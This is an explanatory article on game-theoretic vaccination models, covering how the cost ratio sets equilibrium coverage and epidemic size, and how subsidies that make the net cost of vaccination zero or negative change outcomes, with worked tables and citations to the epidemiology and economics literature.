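# Vaccination subsidies and negative vaccination costs in epidemic games

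## What is a vaccination game, and what does a negative vaccination cost mean?

A vaccination game is a mathematical model of an epidemic in which the people at risk decide whether to vaccinate. It combines a model of how an infection spreads with game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Each person makes a single choice, usually before the outbreak starts. Vaccinating has a known cost. Staying unvaccinated has no initial cost but carries a risk of infection, which shrinks as more people vaccinate.

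Governments often subsidise vaccines, and some have paid people to take them. *Simple economics of vaccination* (Villota-Miranda and Rodríguez-Ibeas, 2024) gives the example of Serbia, which paid 25 euros to everyone who got vaccinated against Covid-19. A large enough payment makes the cost of vaccination negative, so that people gain from it and may want the vaccine even when no disease is circulating. Most vaccination games leave out this possibility.

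### How infection risk depends on coverage

The usual starting point is the susceptible-infected-recovered model, or SIR model, which Kermack and McKendrick published in 1927. It sorts the population into people who can still catch the disease (S), people who have it and can pass it on (I), and people who have recovered and cannot catch it again (R). Each letter stands for a share of the population, and the shares change over time as follows:

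dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

Susceptible people catch the disease from infected people at a rate set by β, which combines how often people meet and how easily the infection passes when they do. Infected people recover at rate γ, so an infection lasts 1/γ on average. People whose vaccine works perfectly stay out of all three groups. Coverage, p, is the vaccinated share of the population, so S starts at 1 − p.

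The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible. The R does not refer to the recovered group. In this model R0 = β/γ. Goodkin-Gold, Kremer and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Vaccine Subsidies for Epidemic Diseases*, cite estimates from 1.1 for SARS to 16–18 for measles and whooping cough. Once some people are immune, a case infects R0 × S others on average, and if that product is below 1, the outbreak shrinks from the first day. An outbreak therefore cannot grow when coverage is at least 1 − 1/R0, the herd immunity threshold. This threshold is 50% for a disease with an R0 of 2 and about 94% for measles.

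Someone deciding whether to vaccinate needs a different number: the infection risk φ, which is the probability that an unvaccinated person catches the disease at some point in the outbreak. Dividing the first equation by the third gives dS/dR = −R0·S, so the susceptible group shrinks exponentially as past infections pile up. By the end, an unvaccinated person has escaped with probability e^(−R0 × epidemic size), where epidemic size means the share of the whole population that caught the disease. Only unvaccinated people catch it, so the epidemic size is (1 − p)φ. If the outbreak began with a mere handful of cases, then

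φ = 1 − e^(−R0(1 − p)φ).

Since φ stands on both sides, a computer has to find it numerically. Take a disease with an R0 of 2, and suppose that an infection costs a person the equivalent of 100 euros in illness and lost work:

| Coverage (p) | Infection risk if unvaccinated (φ) | Epidemic size | Expected loss if unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% | €80 |
| 20% | 64% | 51% | €64 |
| 36% | 40% | 26% | €40 |
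| 45% | 18% | 10% | €18 |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | €0 |

The risk falls slowly at first, then quickly as coverage nears the threshold. A large number of seed infections (people already infected when the others decide whether to vaccinate) would keep φ somewhat above zero even at 50% coverage.

Diseases that never go away need a different curve. Villota-Miranda and Rodríguez-Ibeas let newborns replace people who die, so the disease settles at a steady level, and they take φ to be the lifetime chance of catching it. This gives φ = 1 − 1/(R0(1 − p)). With an R0 of 2 and no vaccination, φ is 50%, compared with 80% in the single-outbreak model, though the herd immunity threshold is the same in both.

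### Equilibrium, free-riding and externality

Suppose that vaccinating costs each person 40 euros, counting money, time and discomfort. If nobody else vaccinates, a person who stays unvaccinated has an expected loss of 80 euros, so the vaccine is worth having. At 45% coverage the expected loss is only 18 euros, so the vaccine is not worth having. At about 36% coverage the two choices cost the same, and no one can do better by changing only their own choice. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. It could be that 36% of people always vaccinate, or that each person vaccinates with probability 0.36; the infection risk is the same either way. If vaccinating cost 90 euros, more than the expected loss at any level of coverage, staying unvaccinated would be a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever others do.

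Vaccination at equilibrium is well below the 50% that would stop the outbreak because people free-ride, staying unvaccinated and relying on the protection that others' vaccination gives. In the example, 26% of the population catch the disease, while another 38% skip the vaccine and stay healthy. *Evolutionary vaccination dynamics under higher-order reinforcement pressure* (2026) calls this second group "successful free riders" and assigns them a cost of zero.

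Free-riding makes sense for each person but raises the average cost across the population. Goodkin-Gold and colleagues show that the benefit of one more vaccination to other people equals the private benefit multiplied by R0S∞/(1 − R0S∞), where S∞ is the share of the population still susceptible when the outbreak ends. At the 36% equilibrium the multiplier is about 3.3, and one extra vaccination prevents roughly 1.7 infections, 0.4 in the vaccinated person and 1.3 in other people. The person weighs 40 euros of private benefit against 40 euros of cost and ignores the 131 euros of benefit to everyone else. Economists call such an ignored effect on others an externality. At equilibrium everyone bears an expected cost of 40 euros, the same as if the whole population vaccinated, whereas at 50% coverage the average would be 20 euros.

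Bauch, Galvani and Earn (2003) estimated this gap for a bioterrorist smallpox attack on the United States in *Group interest versus self-interest in smallpox vaccination policy*. In their model, people either get vaccinated in advance or wait and seek the vaccine only after an attack. The only cost they counted was the risk of death, which they set at one in a million from the vaccine and 30% from smallpox if infected, and they assumed a 1% chance of an attack. Self-interested people would stop at 19% coverage, while 47% would minimise deaths, and the shortfall would raise expected deaths by 54%. When they redrew the uncertain parameters 100,000 times, self-interested coverage never exceeded the group's optimum.

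In polls at the time, however, about 60% of Americans said they would take the vaccine in advance. The model can reproduce that figure if people put the risk of an attack at 4.7%, so they may have feared smallpox more than the authors did. Or they may not have been making this calculation. In *Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens*, Ntais and Talias (2026) reserve the term free-riding for cases where the cost to a person exceeds the private benefit but not the private and external benefits combined. They warn against applying it to people who go unvaccinated because they cannot reach a clinic. Trust and social norms also affect vaccination decisions, so the equilibrium is better read as a benchmark than as a forecast.

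The smallpox paper came late in a gradual merging of epidemiology and economics. Classical epidemic models ignored human behaviour, as Wang, Bauch and colleagues recount in *Statistical physics of vaccination* (2016). In *Individual versus public priorities in the determination of optimal vaccination policies* (1986), the epidemiologists Fine and Clarkson pointed out that governments tend to judge a vaccine by its financial cost and individuals by its perceived risks, and that some vaccines also protect people who never take them. In *Externalities and compulsary vaccinations* (1991), the economists Brito, Sheshinski and Intriligator argued that forcing everyone to vaccinate is worse than free choice, since under free choice anyone who wants the protection can still have it and those who decline are better off declining. Free choice still misses the optimum, but taxes and subsidies can reach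 it. Economists then began to include the SIR model in their models of the vaccination decision, and in 1997 Geoffard and Philipson used an epidemic model to show that a vaccine seller with market power would not eradicate the disease. In 2004, after the smallpox study, Bauch and Earn published the equilibrium analysis that Villota-Miranda and Rodríguez-Ibeas, among others, use as their starting point. Game-theoretic models have since spread from vaccination to distancing and mask-wearing, according to the review *Recent trends in socio-epidemic modelling* (2025).

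### What goes into the net vaccination cost

The 40 euros in the example combine several kinds of cost. Villota-Miranda and Rodríguez-Ibeas list the time it takes to get to a vaccination centre, the pain of the needle and the vaccine's adverse effects. Ma (2024), in *Vaccination Equilibrium*, adds inconvenience and the psychological discomfort some people feel about taking medicine. Amann and Alyousuf (2026), in *Type Heterogeneity under Private Information*, include perceived health risks. A fear counts whether or not it is well founded, because the person acts on it. The net vaccination cost is the sum of these costs and the vaccine's price, minus any payment for vaccinating. Dividing it by the cost of being infected gives the cost ratio, r. With a perfect vaccine, a person who cares only about these costs vaccinates when φ is greater than r, so the two costs affect the choice only through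 their ratio.

Say that the 40 euros consist of a price of 20, time worth 12, and discomfort and feared side effects worth 8. Public money can then do four different things:

| Policy | Public money per person | Net vaccination cost | Cost ratio (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial subsidy: half the price | €10 | €30 | 0.3 |
| Free vaccine | €20 | €20 | 0.2 |
| Free vaccine and €20 in cash | €40 | €0 | 0 |
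| Free vaccine and €30 in cash | €50 | −€10 | −0.1 |

Making the vaccine free removes only half of its cost in this example, and people who are short of time or afraid of needles will still hesitate. Even a negative price doesn't guarantee a negative net cost. Ma allows a subsidy to push the out-of-pocket expense below zero while the discomfort and lost time remain. A free vaccine with 10 euros in cash has a price of −10 but a net cost of +10, so people still weigh the vaccine against the risk of infection, as in the ordinary game. In the third row, any risk of infection is reason enough to vaccinate. Only in the last row is the net vaccination cost negative. There, a person gains 10 euros by vaccinating even if infection is impossible, so vaccinating is a dominant strategy.

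In Amann and Alyousuf's model, the government can subsidise vaccinated people, tax unvaccinated people, or do both. The two policies are combined as a single net subsidy because behaviour depends only on the difference in money between the two choices. A fine of 50 euros for refusing the vaccine would therefore shift the choice exactly as far as the 50 euros of public money in the last row.

### Transfers and real benefits

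A negative cost can come from a subsidy or from an additional health benefit, and the two have the same effect on behaviour but not on welfare. In the last row of the table, the treasury pays the subsidy. The vaccinated person gains 10 euros and taxpayers lose 50, so society loses 40 euros through the dose (if its price reflects what it costs to make), the lost time and the discomfort. If there is no subsidy but the injection also gives the person protection worth 50 euros against a second disease, the net cost is again −10 and the person again vaccinates whatever others do, but society also gains 10 euros. Once the first disease can no longer spread, each further subsidised vaccination uses 40 euros of resources without any benefit, while each vaccination that also protects against the second disease still adds 10 euros.

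Economists account for this difference when they calculate welfare. Goodkin-Gold and colleagues measure welfare as the harm avoided minus the cost of producing the vaccine, with no term for the subsidy. Villota-Miranda and Rodríguez-Ibeas subtract the payment from the costs of vaccinated people and then add the same sum back as public spending, so it cancels out. Amann and Alyousuf leave transfers out of welfare, explicitly assuming that the government can raise the money without distorting anything else. Real taxes rarely meet that condition, and when they don't, the payment itself has a social cost.

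Some private benefits cannot make the net cost of vaccination negative, because they disappear when the risk of infection does. *Who Vaccinates When Others Matter?* (Amann and Alyousuf, 2026) models altruists who count the expected infection losses of people in their own social circle. Protecting those people is one such benefit. Social approval is more likely to make the net cost negative, since neighbours may still disapprove of the unvaccinated long after the last case.

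### Why most models assume a positive cost

The restriction to nonnegative costs probably comes partly from the early models, which were about vaccine risk. Bauch and colleagues counted the cost as a probability of death, and a probability cannot be negative. Later models included money and time in the cost but kept the restriction. In *Game-Theoretic Vaccination Against Networked SIS Epidemics and Impacts of Human Decision-Making* (2017), for instance, the relative cost lies strictly between 0 and 1. The upper limit excludes a vaccine that costs more than the illness, which nobody would take, and the lower limit excludes one that people would take without any threat of disease. People's choices can depend on one another only between these limits, so a game theorist would naturally study that range.

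Even models built to study subsidies tend not to let the cost of vaccination fall below zero. *The Impacts of Subsidy Policies on Vaccination Decisions in Contact Networks* (2012) includes a scheme in which the government covers a proportion δ of the cost c and the person bears the remaining (1 − δ)c, which cannot be negative. Villota-Miranda and Rodríguez-Ibeas consider cash payments but cap them at the sum that makes vaccinating no more costly than going without. At that level of payment, coverage in their model has already reached the herd immunity threshold, so paying more would prevent no further infections.

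## How does the cost ratio determine coverage and epidemic size when vaccination is costly?

When everyone has the same costs and the vaccine works perfectly, coverage p settles where the infection risk φ(p) equals the cost ratio r. There is only one equilibrium because φ falls steadily as coverage rises towards the herd immunity threshold. If a vaccine costs a tenth as much as an infection, people who go without it have a 10% chance of infection at equilibrium, whatever the disease. The disease determines how many others have to vaccinate to bring the risk down to that level.

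### A single outbreak

For one outbreak that starts with few cases, putting r in place of φ in the equation 1 − φ = e^(−R0(1 − p)φ) and taking logarithms gives

R0(1 − p\*)r = −ln(1 − r),

where p\* is equilibrium coverage. Dividing both sides by R0·r gives the unvaccinated share of the population, and multiplying that share by the risk r gives the epidemic size:

1 − p\* = −ln(1 − r)/(R0·r)

epidemic size = −ln(1 − r)/R0

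Both formulas hold when r is above zero and below φ(0), the infection risk when nobody vaccinates. If r is higher than φ(0), nobody vaccinates and the outbreak runs its natural course. With an R0 of 2 and a 40-euro vaccine against a 100-euro infection, the formulas return the 36% coverage and 26% epidemic size of the earlier example. With an R0 of 3, which puts the herd immunity threshold at 66.7%, they give:

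| Cost ratio (r) | Coverage (p\*) | Shortfall from the threshold | Epidemic size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.94 | 0% | 66.7 points | 94% |
| 0.9 | 15% | 51.9 points | 77% |
| 0.7 | 43% | 24.0 points | 40% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 12.9 points | 23% |
| 0.2 | 63% | 3.9 points | 7.4% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 1.8 points | 3.5% |
| 0.05 | 66% | 0.9 points | 1.7% |

A discount, which lowers the cost by the same amount for everyone who vaccinates, can have no effect if the vaccine is expensive enough. If an infection costs 100 euros, for example, taking 50 euros off a 150-euro vaccine only lowers r to 1, and coverage stays at zero. Once r is below 0.94, coverage rises quickly as r falls, from 15% at r = 0.9 to 54% at r = 0.5. That decrease in r spares more than half the population an infection.

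When the cost ratio r is already low, reducing it further raises coverage only slightly but cuts infections steeply. Lowering r from 0.2 to 0.1 raises coverage by 2 percentage points and cuts infections by more than half. In a town of 100,000 people, about 2,070 more would vaccinate and about 3,930 fewer would catch the disease. A health department that judged this discount by uptake alone would probably call it a failure, and a survey with a margin of error of 2 percentage points might not detect the rise in coverage.

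### Why infections respond more than coverage

An outbreak starts to shrink when the susceptible share falls to 1/R0, which is a third when R0 is 3. The share keeps falling after that, because people infected at that moment still infect others. If coverage is slightly short of the threshold, the susceptible share starts slightly above a third and ends about as far below it. The epidemic size is therefore about twice the shortfall, as the lower rows of the table show. When r is small, the shortfall is roughly r/(2R0) and the epidemic size is roughly r/R0.

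All these infections occur in the unvaccinated third of the population, so each unvaccinated person's risk is about six times the shortfall in coverage. When r is 0.1, the last 1.8 points of coverage would reduce that risk from 10% to zero. People stop vaccinating before then because a small rise in coverage lowers the risk to the new, lower cost.

If the cost ratio r starts below φ(0), infections fall at least in proportion to r, so halving r at least halves the epidemic size. The same discount prevents more infections when the vaccine is expensive. With an R0 of 3 and an infection that costs 100 euros, taking 10 euros off a 90-euro vaccine prevents infections in 23% of the population, while taking 10 euros off a 20-euro vaccine prevents them in 4%.

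A more contagious disease causes fewer infections at a given cost ratio, because the epidemic size is inversely proportional to R0. If r is 0.2, the epidemic reaches 11% of the population when R0 is 2, but only 1.5% when R0 is 15. Unvaccinated people have the same 20% risk of infection in both cases, but far fewer people stay unvaccinated when the disease is more contagious.

In *Open-minded imitation can achieve near-optimal vaccination coverage*, Xin, Gerberry and Just (2018) apply the single-outbreak model to seasonal flu. They set r at 1/12, near the top of the range that earlier work derived from outbreaks in the United States. They also cite a study that found a vaccination game to be consistent with the American pattern, in which roughly half the population skips the flu shot each year. At r = 1/12, the formula gives 50% coverage if R0 is 2.1, but only 30% if R0 is 1.5. The agreement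 with the American pattern is therefore weak evidence unless the R0 of flu is known quite precisely, and flu vaccines are also far from perfect.

Near the threshold, each additional vaccination prevents about two infections, which also affects what coverage is best for the population as a whole. Xin and colleagues prove that if a vaccination costs no more than an infection, the average cost per person keeps falling until coverage reaches the threshold. If it costs between one and two times as much as an infection, the best choice can depend on where coverage starts. Suppose R0 is 3, a vaccination costs 150 euros and an infection costs 100. The average cost per person is 94 euros with no vaccination and 100 euros at the threshold, so a country that has not started vaccinating should not start. At 60% coverage, however, the average is about 103 euros, and continuing to the threshold would lower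 it, since each of the last 150-euro vaccinations prevents about two 100-euro infections. If a vaccination costs more than twice as much as an infection, the best coverage is always below the threshold.

### A disease that never goes away

For measles and other diseases that births keep going, φ is the lifetime risk of infection, 1 − 1/(R0(1 − p)). Setting it equal to r gives

p\* = 1 − 1/(R0(1 − r)),

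as long as r is below 1 − 1/R0. At higher cost ratios nobody vaccinates. The share of each generation that catches the disease is (1 − p\*)r, or r/(R0(1 − r)). For a disease like measles, with an R0 of 16 and a threshold of 93.75%, this gives:

| Cost ratio (r) | Coverage (p\*) | Share of each generation infected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 37.5% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 6.3% |
| 0.2 | 92.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.1 | 93.1% | 0.69% |
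| 0.05 | 93.4% | 0.33% |

Here the infected share equals the shortfall in coverage, whereas in a single outbreak it was about double. In the long run, one person in 16 is never vaccinated or infected, and everyone else becomes immune one way or the other, so each missing vaccination leads to one infection. In relative terms, infections are still far more sensitive than coverage. Halving r from 0.2 to 0.1 raises coverage by less than 1 percentage point but cuts infections by more than half.

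The cost ratio for measles is tiny when measured in money. *Social imitation dynamics of vaccination driven by vaccine effectiveness and beliefs* (Fu, Zhuo and Chen, 2025) cites estimates of $20 for a dose of vaccine and $10,376 for treating an infection, which would make r about 0.002. Self-interested parents would then stop vaccinating about 0.01 percentage points short of the threshold, and measles would infect 12 of every 100,000 children born. Coverage in many places is much lower. For the formula to yield 90%, r would have to be 0.375, meaning that parents regard vaccination as more than a third as bad as measles. The ratio parents perceive may be higher than 0.002 because they do not usually pay the full treatment bill and the price of a dose leaves out time and fear, but it is hard to explain a nearly 200-fold difference by lost working hours. Either fear of the vaccine makes up most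 of the perceived cost, or many unvaccinated children have parents who are not making this comparison.

The cost ratio also falls if infection becomes more costly, and equilibrium coverage rises just as it does when the vaccine becomes cheaper. A cheaper vaccine lowers the average cost at equilibrium, but Villota-Miranda and Rodríguez-Ibeas point out that this average does not depend on the cost of infection. If the cost of infection doubles, people vaccinate until the risk has halved, and the expected loss again equals the cost of the vaccine. They conclude that campaigns to make people more afraid of the disease are pointless. That follows if the fear itself counts as a cost. But if people had been underestimating the disease, a warning would make them better off, because fewer would catch it and no infection would be any worse.

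### Why coverage stops short of the threshold

In both models, any positive cost leaves coverage below the threshold, however small the cost is. At the threshold the infection risk is zero, so a person who skips the vaccine saves its whole cost and gives up nothing. Bauch and Earn (2004), in *Vaccination and the theory of games*, made this argument about childhood vaccines. Once enough people are immune, they wrote, even the slightest risk from the vaccine outweighs the risk from infection, so self-interest might prevent a voluntary programme from eradicating a disease. (A cost of exactly zero removes the obstacle.)

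The argument holds only if the infection risk falls to zero at the threshold, and it does not if many people are already infected. If 1% of the population has the disease when the others decide whether to vaccinate, with R0 at 3 and r at 0.1, equilibrium coverage would be about 74%, well above the threshold of 66.7%. Even a shrinking outbreak would infect a tenth of unvaccinated people at that coverage.

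The endemic formula also describes a programme that has been running for a long time. *Rapid Emergence of Free-Riding Behavior in New Pediatric Immunization Programs* (Bauch, Bhattacharyya and Ball, 2010) models the first years of a free, voluntary programme against a disease like measles. It treats the children born in each year as a separate group, whose risk depends on what earlier and later groups do. Full vaccination is the equilibrium for the first groups, because they grow up while the disease is still common. Free-riding begins within two to five years. Coverage then dips but stays fairly high if the disease is severe, whereas if it is mild, coverage swings widely and in some years no parents vaccinate. A country could therefore exceed the threshold for several years without any subsidy and then see coverage fall with no change in the vaccine's cost.

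Eradication under voluntary vaccination is easier to reconcile with the theory than it may seem. In *Statistical challenges and opportunities in modelling coupled behaviour-disease dynamics of vaccine refusal*, Bauch notes that universal vaccination programmes have eliminated measles in many countries. Some of those programmes were compulsory. Where parents chose freely, a cost ratio of 0.002 would still have left so few cases that the disease could easily have died out by chance, which cannot happen in a model that treats the population as continuous shares. For a trusted vaccine with a low cost ratio, the gap between equilibrium coverage and the eradication threshold may be too small to matter in practice, but it matters much more when people come to see the vaccine as dangerous.

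### Vaccine scares

Bauch and Earn defined r as the perceived risk from the vaccine divided by the perceived risk from infection, so a vaccine scare is a sudden rise in r. With an R0 of 16, coverage falls by less than 6 percentage points as r rises from 0.1 to 0.5, but by 50 points as r rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Nobody vaccinates when r is above 0.94.

They concluded that scares tend to cause larger drops in uptake for diseases that spread more easily, such as measles and whooping cough, because coverage against these diseases starts higher and has further to fall. This follows from the formula only for severe scares. If r rises from 0.1 to 0.5, coverage against a disease with an R0 of 5 falls by 18 percentage points, about three times the fall for a disease with an R0 of 16. The fall is larger for the more contagious disease only when r rises above about 0.93, by which point coverage against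 the less contagious one is already zero.

Their other result is that coverage is hard to restore, even after the perceived risk of the vaccine has fallen a long way. Wang and colleagues explain in their review that parents have a stronger incentive to abandon the vaccine during a scare than to return to it afterwards. Suppose an infection costs 100 units, R0 is 16, and a scare raises the perceived cost of vaccinating from 10 units to 200. A parent who refuses the vaccine saves 190 units at the start of the scare, and still saves 106 when nobody else is vaccinating. These savings grow with the perceived cost, without any upper limit. When the cost returns to 10, the first parents to vaccinate again gain 84 units each, but this gain shrinks as coverage recovers, to 59 units at 80% coverage, 28 at 90%, and less than 1 at 93%.

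The equilibrium is the same before and after the scare. Weak incentives can slow a recovery, but its speed depends on how quickly people react to small gains, which the equilibrium calculation doesn't include.

Britain's whooping cough scare of the 1970s fits this pattern. Coverage fell from about 80% to about 30% over five years, according to Bauch, and Fu and colleagues report that in England and Wales it rose from 30% in 1978 to 91% in 1992. With an R0 of 16, the formula can produce the fall if r rose from 0.69 to 0.91. Parents before the scare probably did not think the vaccine was two-thirds as bad as whooping cough, so the model with identical parents explains the shape of the collapse more plausibly than the 80% coverage that preceded it.

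Bauch and Bhattacharyya (2012), in *Evolutionary Game Theory and Social Learning Can Determine How Vaccine Scares Unfold*, tested a model of this kind on the whooping cough vaccine scare and the later scare over the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. In their model, parents respond to the amount of disease around them but learn from one another, so they change their minds gradually. Bauch reports that under most assumptions about how perceived risk changed over time, this model fitted the whooping cough data better than versions without the learning or without the response to disease. When parents switched as soon as switching benefited them, coverage fluctuated in a way unlike any known vaccination record. Fitted to the first seven years of the whooping cough scare, the full model predicted the next ten well. It did not predict the MMR scare well, possibly because measles outbreaks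 in those years were too irregular for a model that leaves out chance events.

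## What changes when the cost reaches zero or turns negative?

A subsidy lowers the cost ratio r, whereas a vaccine scare raises it, and a large enough subsidy makes r zero or negative. If people are identical and the vaccine works perfectly, nearly all the health benefit comes before r reaches zero. As r falls towards zero, coverage approaches the herd immunity threshold and the epidemic size approaches zero. When r is negative, everyone vaccinates, but the extra coverage prevents almost no further infections.

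### From a small cost to a small gain

Take the 40-euro vaccination and the 100-euro infection again, now in a town of 100,000 people and with an R0 of 3. The outcome depends on how much of the 40 euros the government covers:

| Public money per person | Cost ratio (r) | People vaccinated | People infected | Total public spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €30 | 0.1 | 64,900 | 3,510 | €1.9 million |
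| €39 | 0.01 | 66,500 | 335 | €2.6 million |
| €40 | 0 | 66,700 to 100,000 | 0 | €2.7 to €4.0 million |
| €41 | −0.01 | 100,000 | 0 | €4.1 million |
| €50 | −0.1 | 100,000 | 0 | €5.0 million |

Raising the payment from 30 to 39 euros leads about 1,600 more people to vaccinate and prevents about 3,200 infections. Raising it by another 2 euros leads 33,500 more people to vaccinate but prevents only 335 infections. This second increase also adds 1.5 million euros to public spending, because 50% more people claim the payment.

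The jump in coverage at zero cost is always 1/R0, the share of the population that can stay susceptible without an outbreak growing. It is 50 percentage points for a disease with an R0 of 2 but only about 6 points for measles, because keeping a measles outbreak from growing already requires vaccinating nearly everyone.

As the cost of vaccination passes through zero, only coverage and the public budget jump, while people's own finances change smoothly. With a subsidy of 39 euros, everyone in the town has an expected loss of 1 euro, either from the vaccine or from the 1% risk of infection. With a subsidy of 41 euros, everyone gains 1 euro.

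When the net cost is exactly zero, every vaccination coverage from the herd immunity threshold up to 100% is an equilibrium. In *Exploring Voluntary Vaccinating Behaviors using Evolutionary N-person Threshold Games*, once coverage is above the threshold, vaccinated people lose the cost of the vaccine and unvaccinated people lose nothing. If that cost is zero, the two groups do equally well, so nobody has a reason to switch. Habit or a doctor's reminder could determine where in that range a population ends up.

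At zero cost, coverage below the threshold is not an equilibrium, because any risk of infection is reason enough to vaccinate. If coverage in the town fell to 60%, an unvaccinated person would face a 31% risk of infection in the next outbreak, which is a strong incentive to vaccinate. But people may not notice that risk until cases appear. A slightly negative cost solves this problem, because people no longer need to follow the state of the disease to make the right choice. It also ends free-riding, in the sense that nobody is left unvaccinated.

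### When many people are already infected

Seed infections remove the sudden jump because they keep the infection risk above zero even when everyone else has vaccinated. Goodkin-Gold and colleagues calculate this remaining risk. Let I0 be the share of the population infected when people decide whether to vaccinate. Each infected person makes R0 potentially infectious contacts, so each member of the population receives R0 × I0 of them on average. If all the others are immune, the lone unvaccinated person can catch the disease only from the seed infections, and does so with probability 1 − e^(−R0 × I0). With a perfect vaccine, every susceptible person vaccinates if r is below this probability, which is about 0.03 when R0 is 3 and 1% of people are infected.

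Coverage then climbs steeply before r reaches zero:

| Cost ratio (r) | Coverage, almost no seed infections | Coverage, 1% already infected | New infections, 1% already infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 63% | 67% | 6.4% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 74% | 2.5% |
| 0.05 | 66% | 85% | 0.7% |
| 0.04 | 66% | 90% | 0.4% |
| 0.03 | 66% | 98% | 0.02% |
| 0.02 | 66% | 99% | 0% |

The remaining 1% in the last row already have the disease. In the town, a public subsidy of 38 euros would now get everyone else vaccinated, and a larger subsidy would have no further effect.

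Bauch and Earn ruled out vaccination by everyone susceptible at a positive cost, but Goodkin-Gold and colleagues note that their analysis left out seed infections. That conclusion remains a good approximation at the start of an outbreak, when the infected share, I0, is tiny. It fails when a vaccine arrives late or the disease is very contagious. With 10% of people infected and an R0 of 3, everyone susceptible vaccinates at any relative cost r below 0.26. With 1% infected and an R0 of 16, the limit is 0.15.

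A formula in Goodkin-Gold and colleagues' appendix implies that, as long as some people vaccinate and others don't, the total number infected, including those infected at the start, doesn't depend on how many are infected at the start. More initial infections lead more of the others to vaccinate, which prevents an equal number of later infections. At r = 0.1, the total is 3.5% of the population, so if 1% are infected at the start, only 2.5% catch the disease later. Once everyone susceptible has vaccinated, additional initial infections do raise the total.

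The same response affects the timing of subsidies. Philipson (1999) warns in *Economic Epidemiology and Infectious Diseases* that a slow subsidy can pay for protection people would have bought anyway, because the spread of the disease has already frightened them into buying it.

For Covid-19, Goodkin-Gold and colleagues use British figures from October 2020, when 0.19% of people were infected and 6.2% had recovered. They assume an R0 of 2.8 and a vaccine that works for 80% of people. On these figures, every susceptible person vaccinates if r, the cost of vaccination relative to the harm from an infection, is below about 0.009, or 0.9%. They estimate that producing the vaccine costs only about 0.002% of that harm. But if people would pay 2,000 euros to avoid an infection, time and discomfort worth more than about 18 euros would be enough to keep coverage below 100%.

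A negative cost also differs in practice from a low one because of the 6.2% who had recovered. In this model, recovered people are immune, so they would not pay anything for a vaccine. But if vaccination brings a net gain, they will want it too, and a government that cannot tell who is immune will pay them for doses that protect nobody.

### When the vaccine does not always work

An imperfect vaccine keeps the infection risk above zero for a different reason. Some vaccinated people can still catch the disease and pass it on. Suppose vaccine efficacy, θ, is 0.5, meaning the vaccine makes half of the people who receive it fully immune and does nothing for the other half. If R0 is 3 and everyone vaccinates, half the population is still susceptible and each case infects 1.5 others at first. The outbreak therefore grows, and each susceptible person has a 58% risk of infection.

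Vaccinating halves a person's risk, so at full coverage it is worth 29% of the cost of an infection. Everyone therefore vaccinates once r is below about 0.29. But the vaccine fails for half the population, who still face the 58% risk, so 29% of the population catch the disease. The two 29% figures match only because the vaccine works for exactly half of people. In the town, making the vaccine free would leave 20 euros of time and discomfort, or an r of 0.2. Everyone would already vaccinate at that point, so paying them a further 20 or 30 euros would not prevent any more infections.

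Whether the jump at zero survives depends on whether full coverage can stop the outbreak, which requires R0(1 − θ) to be no more than 1. For an R0 of 3:

| Vaccine efficacy (θ) | Everyone vaccinates if r is below | Infected even at full coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 29% |
| 0.6 | 0.19 | 13% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0% |

With an efficacy of 0.8, coverage approaches 83% as r falls to zero, then jumps to 100%. With the weaker vaccines, coverage reaches 100% well before r reaches zero, so there is no jump. Subsidies still matter at higher costs. When θ is 0.5 and r is above 0.47, nobody vaccinates and 94% of people catch the disease. A discount that lowers r from 0.47 to 0.29 cuts the share infected to 29%. Lowering it further takes a better vaccine or some other way of reducing contact and transmission.

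If the disease is endemic, the corresponding floor is lower. The formulas in *Optimal vaccine subsidies for endemic diseases* (Goodkin-Gold, Kremer and colleagues, 2022) give about 17% for both the limit on r and the infected share of each generation when θ is 0.5 and R0 is 3. *Social vs. individual age-dependent costs of imperfect vaccination* (2023) shows more generally that full coverage is an equilibrium if an index of infection risk, measured when everyone is vaccinated, is at least as high as a threshold that depends on the vaccine's relative cost. The paper proves that at least one equilibrium exists, but some imperfect vaccines allow several.

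Full coverage with real vaccines would stop some diseases but not others. The measles vaccine is 97% effective, according to American government figures that Goodkin-Gold and colleagues cite. With an R0 of 16, full coverage would leave each case infecting about 0.5 others, so the measles vaccine counts as near-perfect. For the Delta variant of Covid-19 they use an R0 of 5.1. With an efficacy of 80%, each case would still infect 1.02 others at full coverage, so a payment that got everyone vaccinated could narrowly fail to stop the disease.

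Infected animals, like failed vaccinations, can leave people with some reason to vaccinate at any coverage. In *A game-theoretic model of Monkeypox to assess vaccination strategies*, the expected cost of going unvaccinated falls to zero at herd immunity if the virus circulates only among people. If it also circulates among squirrels, they keep infecting people, so the expected cost stays above zero.

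### Why demand disappears with the disease

When a vaccine can eradicate a disease, the remaining obstacle is that people stop wanting it. *Disease Eradication* (Geoffard and Philipson, 1995; published in the *American Economic Review* in 1997) compared private with public vaccination. Philipson later restated the argument.

If R0 is above 1, the disease cannot disappear for good while the vaccine has a positive price. As the disease dies out, infections eventually become so rare that the vaccine is no longer worth its price, and demand stops. Babies are still born without immunity, so the susceptible share of the population grows until the disease starts spreading again.

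This holds for any kind of market, and whether people look ahead or consider only the current level of infection. Competition can push the price down to the cost of production, but that is still above zero. A monopolist has an additional reason to keep the price above zero, since eradicating the disease would destroy the market for the vaccine.

Goodkin-Gold and colleagues prove a similar result for imperfect vaccines, with or without subsidies. If the disease disappears in the long run, either the vaccine is free or nobody is buying it. The second case arises when the disease would have died out by itself. So where eradication is possible and requires vaccination, the subsidy has to cover the whole price.

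In their model, the price is a person's only cost, but in the town a free vaccine still has a net cost of 20 euros. People there will stop taking it as the disease becomes rarer unless the government also compensates them for the 20 euros.

Philipson is pessimistic about ordinary subsidies. A lower price raises demand at first, but the resulting fall in infections lowers it again, so the long-run effect on uptake is weak, or zero in the extreme case. This conclusion is right about uptake and eradication, but it understates the effect on health, because infections respond far more than coverage does. A partial subsidy can therefore control a disease well even when it is a poor way to eradicate it.

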